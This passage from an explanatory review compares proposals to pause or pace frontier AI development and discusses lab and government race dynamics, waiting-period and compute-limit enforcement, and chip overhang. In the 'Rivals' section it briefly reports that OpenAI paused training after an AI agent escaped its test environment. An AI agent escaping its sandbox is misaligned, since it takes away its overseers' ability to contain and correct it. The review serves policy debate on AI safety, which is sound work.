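| Aguirre, March 2025 | Hard limits on computing power | Stops it until people decide otherwise |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Tools for slowing down later | None yet |
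| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Pause until federal rules exist, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Stops it at least for a time |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Testing, power to block models, waiting periods | Paces it |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Shared limits that loosen over time | Paces it, or stops it at a limit if safeguards fall short |

#### Rivals

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the basic difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. A company with a three-month lead loses about half of it by waiting six weeks, which is how long Anthropic has delayed training its next model. Developers sometimes accept such losses. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September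 after an agent escaped from its test environment, as Constantin also reports. But both delays were short, and neither company promised to keep waiting if its rivals didn't.

Governments face the same problem. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. That may well work, but it also gives China a reason to see the whole proposal as an attempt to hold it back. Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose a different plan in *AI 2040*, which they discussed on a Lawfare podcast. The United States and China would become extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither has to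 race against what it imagines the other is doing.

#### Enforcement

Waiting periods are easy to understand but may not slow AI progress much. If training took no time and each new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, developers could still go through four rounds a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's own 14-day rule would allow 26. If each round doubled the speed of research, four rounds would make it 16 times as fast within a year. Real training takes time, so there would be fewer rounds, but the example supports a criticism by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who says in Common Dreams that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

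Rules that depend on testing have a different weakness. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict what dangers a model will pose, so approving models one at a time could give companies an official endorsement for carrying on. thezvi expects companies to write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much, and says that evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI haven't received all the access they were promised. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI video tools, worries instead that the regulator would have too much power and that large developers would write rules to keep smaller ones out.

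Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts whether Anthropic wants strong rules. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He says he will change his mind if Anthropic backs a bill like the one in Amodei's essay.

Limits on computing power are probably easier to enforce than judgements about safety, because inspectors can count chips. These limits would also apply to a company that kept its best model internal, as long as the rules covered running AI as well as training it. A limit on each model's ability, like Altman and Brockman's, might not apply to a network of agents that were each below it.

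#### Overhang

If developers agree to stop training stronger models but chip factories keep working, breaking the agreement becomes more dangerous every year. At the hardware growth assumed in the earlier pause example, a developer who broke it after two years could use about six times as much computing power as anyone could at the start, so its next model could be much more capable than existing ones. The temptation to cheat also grows, because the reward for being first increases during the pause.

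Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes to keep investing in chips and research and slow only the release of new models. This would give testers more time with each model before its public release. But the strongest systems would also spend longer inside the companies that built them, which could use them for research, so the proposal could recreate the situation that worries Stix and colleagues.

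Aguirre's plan would reduce the overhang if governments limited the supply of chips as well as their use. He expects people to combine AI tools into sophisticated systems with humans in charge, much as in Drexler's world of services, except that the law would forbid AGI agents. Somebody could still try to assemble one from the permitted tools, as Wei Dai warned, so the agreement would last only as long as inspectors could catch anyone who tried.
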